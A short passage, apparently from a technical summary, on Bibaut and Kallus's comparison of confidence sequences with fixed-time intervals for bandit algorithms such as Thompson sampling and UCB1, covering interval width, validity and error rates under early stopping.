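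The loss is smaller but still substantial when the algorithm is adaptive. Under Thompson sampling with tied arms, the confidence sequence is at least 34% longer than the widened interval based on Han's quantiles, though the sequence also remains valid when the arms are nearly tied. Under UCB1 at long horizons, the Wald interval is already valid, so the extra width has no benefit for an arm chosen in advance.

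Bibaut and Kallus conclude that guaranteeing validity at every time is inefficient for an analyst who cares about only one time, and that exact sequences require bounds on the reward distribution that are often unavailable or very loose. They also note that the width is not excessive if an experiment stops as soon as a well-tuned confidence sequence excludes zero. That stopping rule is the worst case for a true mean of zero, so the error rate is close to the stated 5%.
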